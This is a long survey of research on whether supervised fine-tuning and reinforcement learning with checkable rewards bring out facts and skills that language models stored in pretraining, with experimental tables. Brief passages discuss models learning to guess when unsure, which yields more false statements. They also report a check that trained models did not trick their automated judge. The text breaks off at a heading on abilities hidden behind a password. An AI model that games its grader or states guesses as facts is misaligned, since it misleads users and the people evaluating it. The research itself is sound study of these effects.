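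In a simulation by Ghosal and colleagues, all the fine-tuning examples were true, had the same format as the test and covered facts from pretraining. Models fine-tuned on the most popular facts still did about 10% better than models fine-tuned on the least popular ones. The gap shrank with more pretraining, as one would expect if weakly stored facts caused it.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B separately on two sets of questions whose answers were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One set was about popular subjects, such as the actress Vanessa Angel, and the other about obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. The test questions all had other answers, so a model that had only learned to repeat the three training answers would fail. They report an accuracy of 44.5% after tuning on the popular subjects and 37.4% after tuning on the obscure ones. The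 model scored 20.1% without tuning, so even the obscure set brought out a good deal of knowledge.

The model tuned on popular subjects outperformed the other mainly on questions about obscure subjects, where recall failures are most common. On the most popular fifth of the test questions, the two models did about equally well. The model tuned on popular subjects also attended more to the subject's name, as the theory predicts, though this doesn't prove that attention caused the difference in accuracy.

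The pattern was similar with ordinary question sets. On history questions from MMLU, Llama 2 scored 61.4% after tuning on the half most familiar to it, 55.6% after the least familiar half and 58.8% after the whole set. Mistral 7B scored 68.7%, 59.4% and 67.4%. On two sets of short-answer questions, tuning on a random half worked only slightly worse than tuning on the best-known half. A developer who tunes on a random sample therefore loses little accuracy, as long as the sample includes enough well-known facts.

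### Facts the model has never learned

Facts that the model doesn't know at all should be the worst examples. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with a base version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked each question with ten different prompts, once with greedy decoding and 16 times with sampling, and sorted the facts by how often the model answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned it on equal numbers of facts from each group. The table gives results for a run stopped when accuracy on separate questions was highest, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and for a run of 50 passes.

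| Base model's answers to the training questions | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on always-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Greedy answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Right only when sampling | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

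Fine-tuning on true but unknown facts made the model worse at stating facts it had already learned. After 50 passes through the unknown facts, it missed 44% of the test facts that the base model had always answered correctly.

The harm depended on whether the model had actually learned the unknown examples. It learned them much more slowly than the known ones, so a run that stopped early had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to accuracy during training,

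$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set and the other two terms count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. In a set of 1,000 examples, learning another 100 unknown ones costs about 0.8 points, and learning another 100 known ones adds about 0.7.

Unknown examples lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on types of question that were not in the training data, compared with 8.3 on types that were. Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Ghosal and colleagues' explanation accounts for the larger effect within a question type, but less easily for the effect on other types. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced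 Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites another possible cause, a finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three ways to avoid the harm: early stopping, removing the unknown examples, and replacing the answers in those examples with "I don't know". With the third, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those answers right. It therefore answered only 36% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. The change made its answers more trustworthy but brought out less of its knowledge.

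None of the training sets brought out many of the facts that the base model got right only when sampling. The best accuracy on these facts was 17.2%, though the base model had produced each at least once.

### Half-known facts and the number of examples

Ghosal and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on well-known facts, but in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, facts that the model sometimes got right worked better than those it always got right. The two results are probably compatible. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, 24% of the facts were always known and 23% were sometimes known, so a "best-known half" like the one Ghosal and colleagues used could contain plenty of both. Sometimes-known facts may work better because they train the model to prefer the right answer over a rival, whereas training on an answer that the model already finds almost certain hardly changes its weights.

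Ye and colleagues found the same advantage for half-known facts in five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They grouped facts by how often the base model could complete them across 21 sentence templates, fine-tuned models on 60 or more facts from one group, and tested them on new facts. Accuracy was usually highest with only 240 examples. In some of the fine-tuned models, they then restored the most-changed weights to their pretrained values.

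| Facts in training, by share of completions right (Llama 3 8B) | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 1,920 examples, 20% of weights reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 45.0% | 54.8% |
| Up to 25% | 58.0% | 52.4% | 58.3% |
| 25% to 50% | 59.3% | 58.8% | 62.2% |
| 50% to 75% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| Over 75% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 58.7% |

(The percentages give equal weight to test facts from each of the five groups, so rarely completed facts count for less than they would in a random sample.)

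Ye and colleagues summarise the effect of dataset size by saying that models tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models tuned on 240. That largest gap compares 1,920 unknown facts with 240 half-known ones, so it reflects both the number of facts and their familiarity. Among facts of similar familiarity, the larger set lowered performance by about 10 points for unknown facts and half a point for half-known ones, and raised it slightly for the best-known facts.

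The loss may depend on the number of weight updates rather than the number of examples. Training went through the data once in batches of eight, so 240 examples took 30 updates and 1,920 took 240. Eight passes through 240 examples would also take 240 updates, and the model might lose just as much.

The results of resetting weights support this suspicion. The 20% of weights that changed most accounted for about 92% of the total change. Resetting them raised accuracy for all five of the larger training sets, by nearly 10 points for the unknown facts. The best result in the table comes from 1,920 half-known examples with these weights reset, so the extra examples did contain something useful. But the remaining changes were necessary. When Ye and colleagues reset 40% of the weights, accuracy fell to 22% for one of the larger sets and to 7% for another.

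The finding that up to 90% of the parameter updates did nothing for knowledge suggests that ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights much more than recall requires. This agrees with the experiments in which training a handful of parameters was enough to improve a model. The finding doesn't mean that a developer could discard an arbitrary 90% of the updates.

### Answers that agree with the model

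Unfamiliar facts are also harder, so the damage might come from the difficulty of the questions. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, separated difficulty from unfamiliarity by changing the answers and keeping the questions. They first recorded a base model's answers to multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering or law. They then built three training sets. The first contained questions the model had answered correctly. The second contained questions it had got wrong, with the correct answers, and the third paired those same questions with the model's own wrong answers.

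The table shows accuracy on subjects outside the training field, averaged over the four fields.

| Base model | Correct answers it had given | Correct answers it had not given | Its own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39.6% | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.6% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.1% | 37.2% | 49.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.1% | 58.6% | 63.4% |

Training on the model's own wrong answers worked better than training on the correct ones in all four rows, and in 45 of Ren and colleagues' 48 comparisons, some of which tested the model on the training subjects. The questions were identical, so difficulty can't explain this. The correct answers must have done harm because they contradicted what the model would have said.

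A chatbot doesn't need wrong answers in its training data. A developer can instead leave out the questions on which the model disagrees with the correct answer, or put the necessary information in the prompt, so that the model learns how to answer without having to learn the fact. When Ren and colleagues put the information in the prompt, most of the harm disappeared.

Data that perfectly matched the model's beliefs did not give the best results either. The models that did best after tuning were those whose answers changed least from the ones the base model gave when prompted with a few examples. This kind of fine-tuning preserves what a good prompt can already bring out. Whether it can also bring out facts that such a prompt misses remains an open question.

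### Questions before documents

The remedies so far work with the facts a model has already stored. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, changed how a model stores new facts. They trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, most of which it could not have seen before, and asked it about them without showing it the articles. They also trained it on a separate set of articles with questions and answers.

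| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| New articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Questions with their articles, then new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

Models are usually trained on documents first and questions afterwards. After training in this order, the 7B model answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly, although it could predict almost every word of the articles. When it was trained on questions before the new articles, it answered nearly half correctly. Accuracy rose further, to 48.1%, when the question training began with questions alone and then added the articles they were about.

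For example, an article on *Oppenheimer* includes the sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" in the middle of a paragraph, without repeating the film's title there. A model can learn to predict this sentence from the words around it without linking the editor to the film, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did with employers. If the model has already been trained on questions about who edited other films, training on the article may be more likely to create that link.

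Jiang and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Repeating the new articles during the question training did not improve results with the usual order, so forgetting was not the problem. Giving extra weight to the words that would later be answers didn't help either. When they grouped the repetitions of each example, accuracy was 38.2% if the questions came before their own article and 27.2% if they came after it.

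The method also worked when the practice questions came from subjects other than film. The smaller model's accuracy was 36.9%, up from 23.6% with the usual order, and the larger model's was 55.2%, up from 42.8%.

This remedy has to come before training on the documents, so it can't bring out facts that a finished base model has already stored badly. Training on the new articles until the model could predict them almost perfectly also made it forget some older knowledge. But developers who mix instruction data into pretraining, as Olmo 3's developers did, may already get part of the benefit. Llama 2's original pretraining probably included many questions with answers, which could also explain why fine-tuning after the documents helped it a little. Fine-tuning had failed almost completely on Allen-Zhu and Li's single biographies, but their models' pretraining included no questions with answers.

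### Broad or carefully chosen data

Developers often try to cover as many subjects and kinds of request as possible in fine-tuning data. Testing whether this variety helps requires holding the number of examples fixed, because broader datasets are usually also larger.

For recall, the evidence favours choosing familiar facts over covering many subjects. Ghosal and colleagues' two training sets had the same three types of question and the same three answers, but differed in how well known the subjects were. Even the narrow set of popular subjects more than doubled the untuned model's accuracy on questions with other answers. So a model doesn't need fine-tuning examples of a particular answer to recall it, though the test questions were of the same three types.

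The evidence for varied data is stronger when the aim is to handle unfamiliar requests, as in the experiments with Sokoban and invented capitals, though Siboni and Rostami found that leaving out some types of question can help. None of these experiments measured how many more stored facts a large model could state after training on more varied instructions, with the number of examples held fixed.

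A developer can often achieve both aims by asking about familiar facts in many different ways. The aims conflict when broader coverage brings in specialist subjects that the model knows little about. For example, training on 1,000 questions about maritime law may teach the model to handle legal questions but also to guess. The experiments suggest keeping questions whose answers the model at least partly knows and supplying the relevant text with the rest. If admitting ignorance matters more than stating everything the model knows, "I don't know" is a better training answer for the questions it can't answer.

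Carefully selecting fine-tuning data may gain little over using a natural mixture. With early stopping, Gekhman and colleagues' natural mixture scored 43.5%, practically the same as the best selected set. Selection matters more when a developer can't stop training at the right moment, for example because the data contain many tasks that the model learns at different speeds.

Some of these results hold for larger models, while others have less support. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had at most 682 million weights, though they report similar results in later work with a billion. Ghosal and colleagues used two models with 7 billion weights each. The effect of familiarity has been tested most widely and also appears at 70 billion weights. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on half-known facts scored higher than fine-tuning on unknown ones, by 12 points at 8 billion weights and 14 at 70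 billion. In Ren and colleagues' averages, the advantage of training on correct answers that the model had already given shrank from 15 points at 13 billion weights to 5 at 70 billion. The benefit of training on questions before documents was about as large at 70 billion weights as at 7 billion.

These models all date from 2023 or 2024. A current leading model knows more, so fewer of the facts in an ordinary dataset will be new to it. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta made sure that Llama 3's instruction-tuning examples agreed with what the model had learned in pretraining. Meta's decision shows that at least one major developer took the problem seriously, but it isn't a controlled test.

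The experiments also mostly used short answers, which are easy to mark. A long answer may contain dozens of facts, some known to the model and some not, and Gekhman and colleagues say their method of removing unknown facts would need adapting for such answers. Ghosh and colleagues found that models tuned on long responses made up facts to fill them, which suggests that the problem could be worse with long answers.

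### Examples that the model fails to learn

Models sometimes fail to learn even the examples they are fine-tuned on. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion weights until the loss stopped falling, then tested them on the same examples in multiple-choice form. On average across ten datasets, the models had failed to learn 15.3% of the examples.

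They counted an example as unlearned if the model chose the right option in fewer than 20% of attempts, which with five attempts means never. A model guessing among four options would be right at least once in five attempts about 76% of the time, so the test misses many examples on which the model is only guessing. The true share could therefore be higher than 15.3%.

Xue and colleagues traced the failures to five causes and tried a remedy for each. The base model sometimes lacked knowledge that an example required, or strongly favored a conflicting answer. Some examples contradicted each other, some came early in training and later ones overwrote them, and some were rare or complicated and needed more training. Keeping contradictory examples in separate batches improved accuracy by 2.5 to 2.9 points, and better shuffling and repetition of neglected examples improved it by 1.2 to 1.5 points.

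Better fine-tuning examples can't make up for knowledge that the base model lacks, and the largest gains came from further pretraining. Xue and colleagues collected documents about the facts that the model seemed to lack, continued pretraining on a mixture of these documents and general text, and then repeated the same fine-tuning. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial questions rose by 9.4% to 14.1%, while fine-tuning for longer made little difference.

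The model may already have stored some of these facts. Xue and colleagues classed a fact as missing if the base model repeatedly failed to recall it, but a model can fail repeatedly on a fact that it could complete in the right passage. The new documents may have taught the model some facts and made others easier to recall by presenting them in additional wordings, as the varied biographies did.

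Learning the remaining 15% is not always desirable either. Gekhman and colleagues' model answered new questions best when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. Training until the model had learned every example would probably make it worse at stating facts it already knew.

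## Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers reach knowledge that fine-tuning missed?

Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model towards the trainer's answer, even if the model has no basis for giving it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reinforces only correct answers that the model has produced itself. Developers use it mostly for maths and programming, but a computer can check a trivia answer just as easily. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used RLVR to train models on plain factual questions, and is the most direct test of whether RLVR draws out stored facts.

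### Rewarding correct facts

Training started from three instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The prompt called for one short answer with no thinking. Each model gave five answers to each training question, and a larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, compared each one with the reference answer. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it had the right meaning and 0 otherwise. Training went through the questions eight times.

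Yang and colleagues also removed test questions that asked for the same fact as a training question. This removed about 9% of the test set for Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The training questions didn't cover the remaining facts, so the model can't have learned them from the rewards.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
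| Before this training | 30.2% | 63.5% | 23.5% | 5.4% |
| SFT on the reference answers | 29.5% | 62.4% | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| DPO | 30.5% | 64.4% | 24.5% | 5.1% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 36.7% | 65.2% | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 69.9% | 31.4% | 4.7% |

Across the three models and four question sets, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of 27% relative to its starting value. That average includes SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions on which every model's accuracy stayed between 3% and 6%. On the other three sets, accuracy rose by an average of about 36%, or ten percentage points.

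Larger models gained as well. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 72B went from 34.6% to 49.6% after reinforcement learning. The 7B version reached 34.1%, nearly matching the 72B model's score before this training. An ordinary test score is therefore a poor guide to how much two models differ in the knowledge they store.

On PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects, SFT improved Llama's score by 6.0 points, compared with 7.9 for reinforcement learning, and improved Qwen's by nearly as much as reinforcement learning did. On Natural Questions, the models quickly fitted the training examples during SFT but didn't improve much on new ones. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can make a model worse at recalling familiar ones. Choosing better examples or stopping earlier might have closed some of the gap with reinforcement learning.

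Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers avoids most of this problem, since it uses only answers the model can already produce. On Natural Questions, this achieved 18% to 44% of the gain from reinforcement learning, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to reinforcement learning also making wrong answers less likely.

Using more computation on each answer did not substitute for the training. Taking the most common of 32 sampled answers barely helped, because this method selects the correct answer only if it appears more often than any wrong one. Prompting the models to think step by step helped more, but less consistently than the training did.

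### How a rare answer becomes the usual one

The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for its group of five. If only one answer is correct, the average is 0.2. The correct answer's reward is 0.8 above that, so training makes it more likely, while each wrong answer's reward is 0.2 below, so training makes it less likely. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

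Much therefore depends on whether any sampled answer is correct. The table gives the probability that at least one is, calculated with the pass@k formula.

| Chance that one sample is correct | Seen in 40 samples | In 64 | In 128 | In 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4% | 6% | 12% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 47% | 72% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Sampling five answers in each of eight passes gives 40 samples per question. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand would almost never appear among them, so the training would leave it as rare as before.

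But the probabilities change during training, because training on one question also changes the answers to others. Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question that the models initially got wrong. Where 9 to 16 of those answers were correct, the trained model's single greedy answer was correct about 52% of the time. Where none were correct, it was still correct for 6% to 13% of questions, though the model had never trained on those facts. So the training made stored facts easier to recall in general. The same effect could make the correct answer to a training question likely enough to be sampled by the fifth or sixth pass, even if it was too rare in the first.

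This helps explain an odd result about which training questions are useful. Yang and colleagues sorted questions by how often the model had answered them correctly in 128 samples, then trained on equally large sets from each category. Questions it had never answered correctly made up only about 18% of the full data, but training on them alone gave 83% of the gain from training on all the data. Questions with 3 to 64 correct samples gave 70%. Questions with more than 64 gave only 31%, presumably because all five answers in a group were often correct.

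Training on SimpleQA led to no improvement, even though nearly every question in it is this hard. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of rewards. If a model answers almost no questions correctly at first, training can't start the general improvement that would uncover further answers. Models of this size may also never have stored many of the facts in SimpleQA.

On the other sets, the untrained models usually caught up when they had enough attempts. On Natural Questions, one or two samples from a trained model were about as likely to include a correct answer as 16 or 32 from the same model before training, and by 256 samples the gap had narrowed a great deal. Most of the correct answers that training brought out had therefore been possible but unlikely. (Some successes in 256 attempts will be luck, particularly for questions about years.)

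### How much of the gain is format?

A model can score higher on a factual test because it has learned the expected answer format. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt measured this effect by scoring the same answers in two ways. They trained GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before answering, by rewarding correct answers to TriviaQA questions. Exact match requires the answer to equal a reference answer after minor tidying. The looser measure uses another model to extract the answer and accepts it if it contains a reference answer. For example, if the reference is "Salzburg", then "Salzburg, Austria" fails exact match but passes the looser measure.

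| GPT-OSS 20B | Exact match, before | Exact match, after | Looser match, before | Looser match, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.1% |

On TriviaQA, the gain was 27.1 points by exact match and 9.9 by the looser measure. Most of the exact-match gain therefore came from changes in wording, as one would expect, because an exact match earned twice the reward of an answer that only contained the reference. The 9.9-point gain is better evidence of improved recall. SFT on the model's own correct answers, including its thinking, produced 3.7 of those points.

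Recall improved without visibly better thinking. The model's thinking grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and in many of the questions it newly got right, the correct answer came up earlier. Ma and Hewitt describe the trained model as sometimes just guessing more accurately. Similarly, in the experiments without thinking, correct answers moved from far down the list to the top.

Yang and colleagues used a judge that compares meanings, so "Salzburg, Austria" should have counted as correct both before and after training. But a comparison with human markers suggests that format still had some effect. The markers checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after it, half from Natural Questions and half from TriviaQA. They accepted 56 of the earlier answers and 64 of the later ones, while the judge accepted 45 and 59. In this sample, accuracy therefore rose by 8 points according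 to the human markers and by 14 according to the judge. The judge's figure was higher because it wrongly rejected 11 answers from before training but only 5 from after it.

With so few answers, the difference could be partly chance, and it would be wrong to cut every reported gain by the same fraction. Still, the true gains may be noticeably smaller than the published ones. Yang and colleagues also use this check to rule out that the models learned to trick the judge. The models seem not to have done so, since the judge never accepted an answer that people had rejected.

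An overly strict judge could also explain why some facts seemed completely out of reach. If a model always worded a correct answer in a way the judge rejected, all 128 correct samples would count as failures. A small change in wording would then look like the recovery of a fact the model had seemed unable to recall.

Even so, format is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. SFT on the reference answers teaches the expected form at least as directly, yet it did not improve Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions. SFT may, however, have improved the form while damaging recall. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, which puts even more weight on form, accuracy rose by just 1 to 4 points. They attribute the small gain to too few answers earning a reward.

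Guessing may also contribute, because the reward is 0 for both a wrong answer and declining to answer. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will get more reward on average, because some of its guesses will be right. This brings out knowledge that the model did not state when it declined to answer, but it also leads to more false statements.

### Do the trained models solve anything new?

The training made unlikely factual answers likely, and researchers disagree about whether RLVR does more than this for reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on maths, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of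 maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

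The base models might have succeeded through lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models could solve. The base model had at least one fully valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess would almost never pass all the tests.

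In one of their training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling. Raising the temperature until the trained model's output was as varied as the base model's did not bring that share back up to the base model's level.

They found that fine-tuning on long solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a much stronger reasoning model, did extend what a model could solve. The fine-tuned model beat its base model at every number of attempts. This is ordinary SFT, so the result is the reverse of the one for factual recall. SFT can teach a model methods it would never find by itself, if a person or another model can demonstrate them.

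Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the RLVR methods of the time and suggest that longer training or better exploration could change the result. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues have since argued that prolonged training extends what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model, while several other studies find that RLVR mainly amplifies existing behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this second view with evidence from arithmetic, where the training changed a model's output probabilities but not its internal representations of reasoning errors.

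A total such as pass@256 can also hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable while others stopped being so. If ten problems become solvable and twelve stop being solvable, the total falls by two. The losses came from overtraining on problems the model could already solve. Restricting updates to problems the model failed in all eight attempts raised the share solved within 256 attempts above the base model's. This fits the finding that factual questions with no correct answer in 128 samples were the most useful to train on.

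### New combinations of known skills

It's hard to tell whether a maths solution is new to a model that has read much of the web. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing 25 functions that change a string of letters, with meaningless names such as "func_16". One function might reverse the string and another might repeat it. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B what each function does. Then they trained it on problems that combine two functions, with a reward for the correct final string and no worked examples.

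| Test problems, using functions absent from the reinforcement learning | Before | After reinforcement learning on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Three functions in a row | 5% | about 30% |
| Four functions in a row | 1% | about 15% |

Reinforcement learning on single functions and fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the same two-function problems both failed to produce this effect. The fine-tuned model never solved more than 2.6% of the three-function problems. The skill learned through reinforcement learning on two-function problems also carried over to Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, as long as the model had already learned the game's basic steps.

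Yuan and colleagues argue that studies like Yue and colleagues' partly suffer from a "reranking illusion". When a base model can already solve a problem within a few hundred attempts, it has little new to learn, so training can only make success more frequent. If a benchmark consists mostly of such problems, its overall score will hide what the model has learned on the rest. Training substantially raised pass@k on Yuan and colleagues' own hard problems, which the model had almost never solved even with many attempts.

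This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than choose among a model's usual answers, but not that it can create a skill from nothing, since the model already knew every function and solved a few of the harder problems before this training.

Other experiments agree that combining skills needs its own practice:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate maths skills did well on each one but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the absence of combined problems in the training.
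- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills was not always enough for the combined tasks.
- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate moving objects. It went from almost no success to 60–70% on new combinations of familiar movements, but stayed near zero on movements of a new kind.

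*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues'. The researchers trained models by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems. The models improved a great deal if earlier SFT had included chains of two, but not at all if it had included only single problems, even though they could solve each part. The length of the chains may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with two functions, where a model that knows both will sometimes succeed by itself. A model that has never linked two steps is much less likely to solve a chain of three to five and earn its first reward.

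*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* makes a stronger case that reinforcement learning can create new abilities, because the researchers knew everything the model had seen. They pretrained a small network on simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded only correct final answers. The network learned to solve problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the network on its own correct answers helped at first and then levelled off. This kind of fine-tuning also lagged behind reinforcement learning in factual recall.

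### What the starting model has to offer

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can do before it starts. Two measurements describe this for a given task. One is how often the model produces a complete correct solution when it has many attempts. The other is how reliably it performs each separate step when someone hands it the right starting point for that step. If a solution has $m$ steps and the model performs step $j$ correctly with probability $q_j$, the second measurement is

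$$c = \min(q_1, \ldots, q_m).$$

A model that performs three steps with reliabilities of 99%, 95% and 20% scores 20%, since the weakest step limits the whole solution.

When a model performs the individual steps reliably and often produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can amplify those solutions. If the steps are reliable but complete solutions are rare, the model has trouble combining the steps, and it may need easier combined problems or a few worked examples before reinforcement learning. If the steps are unreliable, the model has to learn them, and further pretraining or SFT is a better place to start.

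Qu tested this on three small models with two operations on five-digit numbers. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. The test problems mixed two to four operations. The table shows single-attempt accuracy before and after the same reinforcement learning.

| Earlier supervised training | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
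| Both, but never mixed | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, then 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both, then 300 mixed examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

All three models that had learned both operations separately performed each one almost perfectly, but none solved any of the test problems that combined them in 64 attempts. Only Gemma improved through reinforcement learning. According to its training logs, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on. As with the rarest facts, the failures on the test did not establish that a correct answer was impossible.

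Mastery of the separate steps only weakly predicted whether reinforcement learning would help. In one condition, the models had practised the second operation only within 300 mixed examples. They almost always failed to perform it alone, yet reinforcement learning raised their accuracy on mixed problems from near zero to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that measuring the steps adds anything to measuring complete solutions. The experiments also involve only small models and an artificial task, and most real problems can be broken into steps in more than one way.

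Skills that a model never acquired seem to be the hardest to add late in training. A later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series on the physics of language models describes a model that learned maths only from error-free solutions and so never learned to correct mistakes. Fine-tuning could teach it error correction only if it lasted about as long as pretraining.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw a similar line without tying it to particular steps. They treat SFT and reinforcement learning as two ways of reducing the same quantity, which they call free energy after its counterpart in physics:

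$$\mathcal{F}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[E(x,y)] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_0).$$

Here $p_0$ is the base model, $q$ is the trained one, and $E$ is low for responses that the training favours. If $E$ is the negative of the reward, this is the RLHF objective with its sign reversed. For SFT, the matching choice is

$$E(x,y) = -\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the probability of the response among the examples. This works as long as the base model gives the response some probability. As $p_0$ approaches zero, the logarithm grows without limit, and it no longer makes sense to describe the training as an adjustment of the base model's probabilities.

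Language models give almost every text a probability above zero, so Li and Liu define a model's "accessible support" as everything it can produce in a realistic number of attempts. Training elicits an ability if it makes something within that support more likely, and creates one if it brings something new into it. Both SFT and reinforcement learning can do either. A large jump in a test score is not enough to show that training created an ability, because a small difference in reward can turn a rare response into the usual one.

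They also warn against comparing reinforcement learning with SFT on ordinary examples, because reinforcement learning benefits from a checker that picks out rare successes. It is fairer to compare it with fine-tuning on successes selected by the same checker. Yang and colleagues included such a run, and reinforcement learning still performed better.

This boundary is weak because it depends on the number of attempts. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 6% chance of appearing in 64 samples and is practically certain to appear in 10,000. The same training would therefore count as creating an ability if the tester drew 64 samples, but as eliciting it if the tester drew 10,000. Li and Liu accept that the boundary is relative, so they want researchers who claim a new ability to specify the mechanism behind the gain, not just report the gain.

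Single facts allow a better criterion, because a model cannot reason its way to an obscure surname it never stored. If a model learns to name the bassist of a little-known band without seeing that fact during reinforcement learning, and a lucky guess is unlikely, the name must have come from pretraining. This counts as elicitation, however rarely the model gave the name before. For questions that join two facts, such as which river runs through a singer's birthplace, the model's ability to combine facts also matters.

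Counting correct samples can't distinguish a fact the model has stored but never produces from one it lacks, since both give zero correct answers in 128 samples. Calderon and colleagues' encoding test could help tell them apart. If the model can complete an encyclopedia passage with the missing name, further training on other questions might get it to give the name as an answer. If it can't, training it on documents that contain the fact is more likely to work than rewarding it for answers it can't produce.

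## Can training bring out abilities that the trainers cannot demonstrate or check?

Supervised fine-tuning needs good examples, and reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers. Trainers have neither for some tasks, such as finding every flaw in a program too long for anyone to read. A model may still have learned to do part of such a task in pretraining, and its trainers could miss this because they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

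### Abilities behind a password

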